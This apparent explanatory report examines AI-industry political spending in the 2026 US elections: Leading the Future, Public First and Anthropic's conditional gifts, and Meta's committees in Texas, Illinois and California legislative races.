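Pledges to the super PACs can't explain the rest of the gap between the announcements and the filings, though. If donors had promised them another $64 million for the midterms, most of it should have arrived by October. Either the money went to nonprofits and state committees, where federal filings don't show it, or donors never gave it. The network has a reason to announce the largest number it can defend, because politicians deciding whether to oppose it will consider the size of its fund.

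Spending was heaviest in the primaries. The party arms had spent about $11 million by the end of April, and the network's total reached $23.5 million by June 22, according to the research group OpenSecrets, cited by WYSU. Citation Needed's final figure for federal races is $37.3 million. About $10 million of the total went to the general election, mostly in safe seats, Stan reported, citing Wired.

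Subtracting $37.3 million in federal election spending and $3 million for Florida from $76 million leaves about $36 million, but Stan puts the network's remaining cash at just over $20 million. Staff, polling and other overhead would explain some of the difference, and later transfers to nonprofits or state committees could explain more. The $20 million may also cover only some of the network's accounts.

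A spokesperson for Public First claimed in October that the network's "biggest backers are walking away." The filings support that only loosely. None of the four main donors had given the super PACs anything after February, but the network still had $34 million, so it had little need to ask them for more. Super PACs can keep unspent money after an election and use it in the next one.

### The case for one national rulebook

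Leading the Future presents its position as a matter of national strength. In January 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto told NOTUS that leadership in AI would define economic growth, national security and "America's role in the global economy." In the group's view, separate state laws slow American developers while China moves ahead, and Congress should replace them with a single standard. Leamer has also said there is "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach.

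The claim about public demand is weaker than the practical case for one standard. People who want Congress to act on AI may want it to add protections without cancelling those their own state has passed. The network's funding doesn't show broad support either, because four people supplied nearly all of its super PAC money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the related objection that a small group of donors can crowd out everyone else who will have to live with the technology.

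Opponents mainly question what would replace the state laws. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said the group opposes attempts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards." NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws had already failed in 2025, with members of both parties opposed.

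The network's conduct gives critics some support. In November 2025 it paid for a campaign to override state laws, before Congress had passed anything comparable. A sincere supporter of national rules could answer that Congress rarely acts without pressure and that the campaign also asked for a federal policy. But the order matters to state legislators, because if state rules are removed first, the industry has little reason to help pass federal ones.

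Its position then softened. By June 2026 it had endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI had endorsed SB 315, Illinois's frontier AI law, according to *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an investigation by the AI news publication Transformer. The network gave up little by endorsing them, since New York's law was final and the Illinois legislature had already passed its bill. But if the network later supports a federal law with weaker duties than New York's, the public can ask why rules it endorsed in one state are too strict for the country.

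### How OpenAI describes its role

OpenAI says it has no part in the network. In a statement on June 1, 2026, quoted by Transformer, the company said it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations." It added that no outside political group speaks for it, and it criticized some of the network's tactics. OpenAI also treats Brockman's gift as personal. Some employees had pressed for a public answer, including at a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs.

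Lehane is the clearest link between OpenAI and the network's origins. The company acknowledges that people setting up the super PAC consulted him in 2025 and says he has no current involvement. He told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way." According to Transformer, people in AI policy believe that Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against the industry's political influence, calls the network Lehane's brainchild.

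Accounts from inside the network conflict on whether OpenAI has funded it. On May 3, Leamer told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say," though they deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

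Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, who gave money to the lead committee that Leamer said funds his group. That would make his messages consistent with most of the denials, but it doesn't fit his description of the funders as corporate. Federal filings show no gift from OpenAI to the super PACs, but they can't show whether it gave to a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret. Greg and Anna Brockman supplied a third of the super PAC money, and one of OpenAI's senior executives advised on the network's creation. There is no public proof that the company itself paid for the network or controls it.

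OpenAI also said in its June statement that groups working on AI policy should not use astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion. Days later, Build American AI, which is part of the network, admitted that an outside vendor had been running anonymous accounts on X for it.

By then the network's main donors no longer wanted the same things. OpenAI had come to support SB 315 and argued that the Illinois, New York and California laws could serve as models for a federal one. The American Innovators Network, a separate group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's endorsements moved toward OpenAI's position, although Andreessen and Horowitz had given it twice as much as the Brockmans. That shift would be hard to explain if the two men had been paying for obedience on each bill. In October, OpenAI's chief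 executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

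## Public First and the other safety-aligned groups

For its first few months, Leading the Future had no rival of comparable size. In late 2025, two former House members, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, set out to build one by founding Public First Action. The 501(c)(4) nonprofit promotes safeguards on advanced AI and supports politicians of both parties who favor them. It became the center of the largest safety-aligned network.

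### How the network is built

Most of Public First's election money starts in its nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors, while Leading the Future's starts in a super PAC, which does. Public First Action finances three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the Republican arm. The third, Public First, mostly collects gifts from individuals and passes them on. By the last filings before the election, it had paid out $4.4 million, of which $4.3 million went to the two party arms (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

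The same filings show that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. The other donors listed in Citation Needed's *Public First* together gave about $4.3 million, so the nonprofit supplied roughly 85 percent of the super PACs' money. Citation Needed's total for the three committees, $12.9 million, is too low because it includes only about $8.6 million of the nonprofit's transfers.

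The network spent at least $23.3 million on independent expenditures in 14 federal races, by Citation Needed's count. Two thirds of that supported Democrats, but $13.2 million was for one candidate, Alex Bores. In the other races, the network spent nearly three times as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats.

### What a candidate has to support

When Anthropic announced its first gift in February 2026, it listed the priorities that Public First Action's political allies should share. They included more openness from AI developers about how they manage risks, a strong federal framework, and opposition to preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic also listed export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at the nearest serious dangers, which it identified as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

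These tests are more specific than Leading the Future's call for a "national regulatory framework", particularly on preemption, because they require a candidate to say what Congress must do before overriding the states. Applying them still takes judgment, since "stronger" could mean several things.

The network can also use these issues to make a different case to each party. Stewart has emphasized protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology away from China. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

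### How much it raised

On June 30, 2026, the nonprofit announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Nobody outside the group can confirm that number. The table compares statements by the group's leaders with what the super PACs had to report.

| Date | Leaders' own account | Super PACs' filings |
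|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | No figure | $50,000 received from the nonprofit |
| February 2026 | Nearly $50 million raised | No filing due |
| March 31, 2026 | More than $50 million in cash | About $5.5 million received from the nonprofit; about $2.8 million in cash |
| June 30, 2026 | More than $80 million raised | About $2.1 million in cash |
| Last filings before the election | No figure | $24.3 million received from the nonprofit |

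Public First's super PACs never held much money. The nonprofit apparently kept the reserve and transferred money for particular races as needed. July filings showed about $2 million in Public First's three accounts and $31.5 million in Leading the Future's main one. Axios wrote at the time that safety groups were far behind in fundraising. By the networks' own figures, the gap was proportionally much smaller, at $80 million against the more than $140 million that Leading the Future had announced in April.

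The secrecy also makes it hard to check whether Public First exaggerated. Carson's February figure could have referred to the nonprofit alone or to the whole network, and a spokesperson didn't answer when Transformer asked which. The transfers show that the nonprofit had at least $24.3 million to give, but they can't confirm the rest.

### Anthropic's gifts and their condition

Anthropic gave $20 million on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued that AI policy would soon affect "nearly every part of public life" and that the company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote the policy. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and complained that most political money was going to organizations that opposed safeguards.

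On July 21 Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. It cited the growing abilities of its own models, one of which, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. The company now said transparency was not enough. It wanted governments to verify developers' safety claims, impose civil penalties and, ultimately, be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not let either state block a release.

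Both gifts carried the same kind of condition. In July Anthropic said the money could support only public education and policy work, and could not be used to "influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office." It had not mentioned the condition in February. Many news organizations assumed the first gift would pay for campaigns, including Bloomberg Government, which titled its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

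In April, Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Anthropic then disclosed that it had barred the use of the money in federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. The timing suggests that the condition may owe as much to legal caution as to principle. The public statement in July went further than the one in April because it also covered state and local races.

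### Whether the condition keeps Anthropic out of elections

Under the condition, Public First Action can't pass Anthropic's money to a super PAC or spend it on ads that ask people to vote for someone. It can still spend the money on lobbying, polling and issue ads, and some issue ads closely resemble campaign ads. In one, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey needs leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and urged them to call and ask him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so the IRS would not necessarily treat it as political activity. There is no public information on whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

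Restricted money can also free other money for campaigns. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If it then receives $20 million restricted to education, it can cover its education budget with the new gift and spend the full $40 million on elections without breaking the restriction.

Tax law limits how much a 501(c)(4) can spend on elections, because election work may not be its main activity. Lawyers have usually taken this to mean less than half of its spending, though the real limit may be lower. Under the usual reading, the nonprofit in the example could spend just under $20 million on elections if it had a budget of $40 million, and just under $30 million if it had $60 million. The restricted gift therefore raises the legal ceiling on election spending by $10 million, even though none of the gift goes to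 elections.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's $40 million raised Public First's ceiling on election giving by up to $20 million, which may have mattered. The nonprofit gave its own super PACs $24.3 million and a Latino-focused super PAC another $2 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the network gave $3 million more to a super PAC backing the House campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. If the nonprofit supplied that money too, its election giving came to about $29 million. Other donors had given it at most about $60 million by the end of June, so without Anthropic it would have been close to the usual limit, unless it raised much more later.

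How much money Anthropic's gifts freed for campaigns depends on what Public First Action would have done without them, which only the group's leaders know. If it would have skipped the extra education work, the gifts only paid for more education. If it would have done that work anyway, such as the $15 million conservative project it announced four days before the second gift, the gifts freed more money for campaigns.

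The first gift probably also helped Public First before anyone knew of the condition. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a rich and fast-growing company made Public First look like a credible match for Leading the Future, which could attract other donors and reassure nervous politicians. Anthropic's money bought no campaign ads, but the gifts very probably let Public First buy more of them.

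### The donors who can be named

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. The company's condition doesn't apply to personal gifts, and the super PAC could spend his donation on campaigns, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted. Much of it probably went to the fight over Bores. Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on him.

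Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million. The largest donations came from Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Jan Leike ($400,000), who leads work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000. Citation Needed also lists $250,000 from Google DeepMind, presumably from an employee. Carson told CNBC that people at OpenAI, Google and X had also donated.

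Employees have also given directly to candidates within the legal limits. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic staff had given Bores $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. Each of these dollars is worth more to a campaign than a super PAC's dollar because the candidate decides how to spend it.

By the end of June, Anthropic had supplied only about a quarter of the nonprofit's announced total, and at least $55 million came from donors the public can't identify. The company's gifts could not lawfully reach the super PACs without breaking its condition, so Citation Needed's description of the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic is misleading for the election money.

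### The smaller groups

Several newer groups joined the safety side during 2026. They are less wary of partisanship than Public First, and some exist mainly to fight Leading the Future.

Guardrails Alliance is the largest of the other safety-aligned groups. Two Democratic organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June with support from tech workers and labor unions. It started with about $5 million, going by the headline of *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026). It supports AI safety rules and stronger workers' rights, and opposes what it considers attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that its super PAC and nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. The group spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

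Thomas has described her opponents as an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector, which is hard to reconcile with Public First's efforts to court Republicans. The group has also angered some Democrats, who warn that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

You Can Push Back has one donor, Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's main backers. The American Prospect reported that Larsen spent $3.5 million in the Bores race. His group also spent more than $976,000 supporting Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado. Larsen has invested in Anthropic, so his spending is harder to separate from the company's interests than a gift from an academic like Cohen.

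Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October. DREAM NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, was close enough to his campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination.

Curi put the safety side's total election spending at $48 million by mid-October. That figure includes gifts by individual donors as well as groups, so it isn't directly comparable to the $37.3 million that Leading the Future spent on independent expenditures. By late June, safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and pro-industry groups $22 million, according to Transformer's figures in Fortune (2026), which used the same measure for both sides.

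The growth of these groups partly addresses a complaint from within the AI safety movement. Leicht argued that advocates had committed too heavily to one political bet, because few established nonprofits had credible political operatives when Anthropic was looking for one to fund.

### Where Alliance for a Better Future stands

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative coalition, launched on March 23, 2026. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project. It calls itself "pro-innovation" and "pro-family", a description that could fit either camp.

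Alliance for Better Future's chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused tech companies of spending millions to win "regulatory and legal amnesty" and eliminate state protections, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). In its launch video, the coalition blamed the richest companies in history for the lack of safeguards and used congressional testimony from parents whose children had been harmed by AI chatbots, according to its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026).

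The coalition sides with Public First against Leading the Future on safeguards and state laws. But its main concern is harm to children and families, while frontier AI laws deal with catastrophic risk, so the coalition and Public First could disagree about what a federal law should contain. The coalition also planned to spend its budget of at least $10 million on lobbying and public advertising and did not announce support for candidates, so it is better described as a policy ally of the safety-aligned groups than as part of their election effort.

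### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that Anthropic promotes rules that would help its business. The argument is plausible because a large developer that already tests its models and publishes its safety practices can meet new requirements cheaply, while a rival may have to change how it works. Some of Anthropic's other proposals would protect it more directly. It wants tighter export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese competitors, and action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

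Anthropic replies that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The laws it has supported fit that description, since they exempt small companies from their heaviest duties. The power to block a dangerous release would also apply to Anthropic. Employees of rival labs also support Public First, which is further evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because they have little reason to pay for Anthropic's advantage.

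Anthropic's reply is fairly strong on transparency and weaker on distillation and export controls, where the policies it says it supports for safety also serve its commercial interest. Crozier (2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies finance organizations that warn about AI. Shared funders are worth disclosing, but they don't establish that Anthropic directs those organizations or that the warnings are wrong.

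### Secret donors and a transparency agenda

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, yet it does not disclose most of its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted in April that Leading the Future's super PAC at least names the people who pay for its campaigns. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen, who gave openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard."

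Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. In a Colorado primary, the fund spent $1 million supporting Rutinel and $1 million opposing Shannon Bird, largely on ads about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Neither group disclosed the transfer before Rutinel won on June 30, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

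Public First's spokesperson said the group had not paid for any particular ad and that Latino Victory Fund chose what to run. The arrangement was legal, and a Latino group may have been better at reaching voters in a district that is 40 percent Latino. But the Democrats' main House super PAC had discouraged the big AI groups from spending in the race, which gave Public First a reason to keep its role quiet.

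Disclosure by AI developers helps the public judge dangerous systems, while campaign disclosure helps voters judge who is trying to influence them. Defenders can cite this difference to explain why someone might care more about the first, but it doesn't justify avoiding the second. Anthropic's condition makes the problem worse because, if the nonprofit followed it, all of the $24.3 million it sent to its super PACs came from donors it has not named.

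### Fighting money with money

Some critics object to the spending on both sides. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz in a small set of "Big AI" donors that has given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. It wants better disclosure, stricter rules on coordination and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending. In this view, a second group of wealthy donors adds to the problem, even if their policies are more popular.

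Safety-side donors answer that staying out would leave politicians to face Leading the Future without support. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, told Curi that he began giving because he didn't want AI companies to repeat the crypto industry's success in 2024. He feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten candidates into silence.

Counter-spending could work even with less money. Eth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first dollars in a race help the most because they make an unknown candidate familiar. By that reasoning, Public First should have spread its money widely, but it put more than half of its counted spending into one primary.

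Eliosoff's argument is reasonable for an individual donor, since one side's restraint would not change the law. It's weaker as a defense of Public First's methods, because the group could have answered Leading the Future's ads without concealing who paid for its own. Candidates who rely on one wealthy network to counter another also still depend on wealthy donors.

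## Meta's committees and the races for state legislatures

Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money on races for Congress. Meta concentrated on state offices, because states were already passing AI laws and state legislative races cost far less to influence. It committed $65 million, then took back $25 million before the November election. In California, where the sums were largest, Google, Airbnb and several billionaires also contributed, though not all of the donors had the same goals.

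### Why Meta chose the states

Meta launched its main committee, American Technology Excellence Project, in 2025. Explaining the decision, Brian Rice, the company's vice president of public policy, complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that threatened investment in AI, Quartz reported. Thirty-eight states had already adopted AI laws that year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, so Meta's complaint covered much more than rules on catastrophic risk.

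Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws. Meta's approach can work even if Congress never acts, since a friendly state legislature may not pass strict rules. That was a sensible hedge after two attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws had failed in 2025.

Meta also needs sites for data centers. The company has AI data centers in Texas, where officials disagree about whether to regulate new ones, partly because of the state's water shortages. The Texas Tribune reported that the leaders of both legislative chambers listed the issue among their priorities for the 2027 session. A federal law on AI models would probably leave most decisions about water, land and electricity to state and local officials, so Meta would have reason to care who holds these offices even if it got the national AI rules it wants.

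### Where the $65 million went

Meta put $45 million into American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Two smaller committees each focused on a single party.

| Committee | Where it worked | Money from Meta | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | State races nationwide, both parties | $45 million, of which it returned $22 million | No separate figure |
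| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California | $20 million, of which it returned $3 million | $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor |
| Forge the Future Project | Republican candidates | $1.365 million in February 2026 | More than $1.2 million in Texas primaries |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democratic candidates | No separate figure | About $750,000 in Illinois primaries |

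The two party committees' money probably came from the $45 million. The Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026) describes Forge the Future as backed by that sum. But Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, found in campaign finance reports that Forge the Future received its February money directly from Meta, so the exact split is uncertain.

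Like Leading the Future, American Technology Excellence Project has bipartisan management. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republican officials.

Meta began withdrawing money in the summer. American Technology Excellence Project paid it two refunds in July and August, and the California committee paid another in August, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. That left $23 million in the national effort and $17 million in California. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not say more. The refunds followed poor results in Texas and Illinois, so Meta may have been disappointed, or it may have budgeted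 more than it could use.

The refunds affect any estimate of AI money in 2026 because many accounts still list Meta's spending as the full $65 million. Other commitments also shrank. Anastasakos notes reports that Greg Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, which would explain part of the gap between the totals the network announced and what its super PACs received.

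### Losses in Texas and Illinois

In Texas, Forge the Future spent the most on Kelly Hancock, who was running in the Republican primary for comptroller. The comptroller collects taxes, estimates how much revenue the legislature can spend and oversees the state budget. The office also administers a sales tax exemption for data centers, which may explain Meta's interest, though it has no general power over AI.

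The committee spent roughly $495,000 on Hancock, nearly 40 percent of what it spent on individual candidates. Its ad for Hancock was about keeping taxes low and did not mention AI or data centers. The committee also backed several Republicans running for the Texas Senate.

Hancock lost to Don Huffines with 23.7 percent of the vote to Huffines's 57.4 percent, according to Branch Politics' *Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, Republican Primary*. But Meta's money was a small part of that contest. The three leading candidates had together reported spending $16 million by the final week, according to Click2Houston (2026). About 2.07 million people voted, so Meta's committee spent about 24 cents per voter, far too little to overcome a deficit of almost 700,000 votes.

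In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow backed candidates in four Democratic primaries for the state legislature. Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and sitting Representative Jaime Andrade lost. The committee spent an average of less than $190,000 per race, a large but not overwhelming sum for a legislative primary.

IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* shows that Meta's losing candidates, Andrade, Kearney and Braun, also had the support of American Future, a committee that the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel funded to stop cities from taxing them. American Future entered ten races, and its candidates won the other seven. Several of those winners were incumbents, so much of the difference between American Future's record and Meta's may come from whom each chose to support.

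Texas and Illinois account for only about $2 million of Meta's known spending. Meta put much more money into California, where its interests were also more visible.

### How the top-two primary helps outside money

The top two candidates in California's primary advance to the November election even if they belong to the same party. In a mostly Democratic district, an outside group can therefore support one Democrat over another in the primary and again in November.

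The first election is in June. If several Democrats run against one Republican, the Republican will often take one of the two places in the second election, and the Democrats compete for the other. Suppose 100,000 people vote. The Republican gets 32,000 votes, the leading Democrat 25,000, the second Democrat 22,000 and the other candidates 21,000 in total. If an outside group persuades just over 1,500 of the leading Democrat's voters to switch to the second Democrat, the second Democrat advances instead. That candidate then faces a Republican in a district where Republicans rarely win, so the June vote has in effect decided who takes the seat.

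The other opportunity arises when two Democrats advance. Republicans and independents can then choose between them, and will often prefer the more moderate one. These voters would have no say in a state where only Democrats vote in the Democratic primary. A business group that wants a moderate to win can therefore seek votes from Republicans and independents as well as Democrats.

Contribution limits increase the advantage. One person can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, so a candidate would need the maximum contribution from more than 1,500 people to match $9 million in outside spending.

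### California Leads and Grow California

Two new committees used this system most. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Grow California, whose main donors were the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Both mainly supported moderate Democrats against candidates to their left, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026), an article for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters.

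*'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026) reported in February that a group of political operatives, including Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Governor Newsom, had set up California Leads with more than $10 million from technology companies. The group is separate from Meta's own California committee, which had $17 million left after its refund. It is unclear how much Meta gave to California Leads or whether the gift was part of the $65 million.

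Independent spending on legislative races reached a record in 2026. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that it had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. Wolffe later found that the two committees accounted for 30 percent of the total. Together they spent $41 million, which implies a total of roughly $137 million.

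Johnson and Kimelman also found that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups, and that half of the ten largest spenders received at least some technology money. Critics see an attempt to buy the legislature, while the industry says it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. The industry's argument has some merit, because most of the money probably came from other sources. But a union or trade association usually pools dues from many members, while a handful of companies and billionaires supplied most of the $41 million.

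Business money was backing moderates in California long before the fight over AI. By 2022, the state's Democrats held such large majorities that Republicans had little influence, and the main contest was between progressives and a moderate "mod squad," according to CalMatters' *Progressives vie with 'mod squad' for power in California Legislature* (2022). In that election cycle, Govern For California, a business-friendly donor network, gave more than $3 million to over 110 candidates, according to San Jose Inside's *Political Donor Network Is Pushing the Envelope on California Campaign Money*. Its donations averaged less than $30,000 per candidate, while the new committees and their allies spent more than $3 million on a single candidate.

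### Assembly District 67

The most expensive of the three races covered here was in Assembly District 67, which includes parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. In April 2026, Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, looked likely to advance from the primary. The California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed her. Her campaign's internal polling showed her well ahead of the next Democrat, Cerritos city councilmember Mark Pulido.

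Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000, so outside groups paid for about 94 percent of the spending on his side. Two cardrooms (licensed gambling halls) spent $500,000 supporting Briceño.

Pulido advanced and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me." As a losing candidate, she had an obvious reason to say so, and her polling came from her own campaign. Still, this is better evidence of an effect than a win alone would be, because the polling gives some indication of where the race stood before the advertising began. The sum was also extraordinary for one seat in an 80-member chamber.

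### Senate District 10

In Senate District 10, in the San Francisco Bay Area, technology companies' committees and investors spent $3.41 million in the primary to support Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember. He eliminated the lawyer and consumer advocate Anne Kepner and the San Jose councilmember David Cohen, and won in November. San Jose Inside's edition of Wolffe's article, *Silicon Valley PACs’ $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026), takes the spending figure from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of such spending.

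The race shows how the primary can settle a seat months before most voters pay attention. The effect of the money is harder to judge, because there is no public measure of Sakakihara's support before the spending started. He already held local office, and two opponents may have split some of the same voters between them.

### Assembly District 12

Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat and Rohnert Park City Council member supported by labor unions, won in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. Her opponent, a Marin County supervisor and also a Democrat, had nearly $4 million in support from a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*. That description of the super PAC fits Grow California and its two main donors.

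The money arrived early and became a central issue in the race. Elward told voters that billionaires and special interests should have no part in deciding it. She also had personal ties to union members in the district. When she was canvassing in Petaluma, a postal carrier got out of his truck to tell her he would vote for her because she had come to a rally and his union's meeting.

Elward's victory shows that a union-backed candidate can win despite this kind of spending, but not that attacking billionaires reliably counters it. Briceño also had labor support, along with the state party's endorsement, and she lost. Outside groups spent more than twice as much against her as against Elward. Elward may also have been better known locally or faced a weaker opponent. With only two races to compare, it's hard to tell which of these differences mattered most.

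### What the committees won in November

In *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, Wolffe (2026) counted at least nine business-backed Democrats among the new legislators, after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million. Almost all of the candidates the committees favored won. Wolffe also notes that a Meta-funded committee supported Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who won an Assembly seat.

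The committees did much worse with Republicans. California Leads backed Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis, both incumbents, and Ed Musgrove, who was running for a state Senate seat in San Diego. All three lost in a good year for Democrats. Click would not comment on their defeats, but said California Leads would continue its efforts for 2028.

Political analysts told KQED that the committees had won mostly in safe Democratic districts. In those districts, a donor only had to help the right Democrat. Strickland, Wallis and Musgrove needed voters to choose a Republican during a national swing toward Democrats, which is much harder for a donor to bring about. The committees' high success rate therefore depends partly on where they chose to compete.

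Nine new members are also a small share of a 120-seat legislature. They can't block an AI bill by themselves, since Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers. Their votes matter more if they join the moderates already there, especially on a bill that Republicans also oppose. Nobody yet knows how they will vote on AI, because the new legislature has barely begun work.

### How much of this was about AI

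AI was a clear motive for Meta and Google. State regulation of AI was growing, and Meta spent a record amount on lobbying in 2025. The industry had also tried to shape half a dozen bills on data centers. Companies with interests in AI and cryptocurrency spent a total of $39 million in 2025 to influence California lawmakers and policy, according to *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (Kimelman, 2026).

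Other donors had different concerns. Airbnb competes with hotels, so its opposition to a hotel workers' advocate probably had more to do with labor and short-term rentals than with AI. Uber, another large donor to outside groups, has fought California for years over whether its drivers are employees.

A proposed state tax on billionaires' wealth also brought in money, because it alarmed many technology investors early in 2026. Larsen said his group had started its committee before the proposal appeared, but he called the tax "a gift" because it "woke up the sleeping giant." He also gave $10 million to a separate committee, Golden State Promise, that tried to keep the tax off the ballot, according to Phoenix Project, a group critical of technology money in California politics. That committee, started by consultants from the crypto super PAC Fairshake, had promised to raise $30 million, but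 Larsen was its only donor.

Grow California was the larger of the two committees, and its best-known donor, Larsen, opposed Leading the Future in the most expensive fight over AI regulation. In the federal elections, he funded You Can Push Back, a safety-aligned group that spent millions supporting Alex Bores. His position on AI makes it especially misleading to treat all of this spending as one industry campaign against AI rules.

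If only California Leads' $17 million is counted as AI companies' money, that money made up roughly an eighth of all independent spending on the legislature. This estimate could be slightly high, because other donors also gave to California Leads, or too low, because it leaves out Meta's own committee and Google's and Meta's gifts to other groups. It is still much more accurate than counting the full $50 million as AI money.

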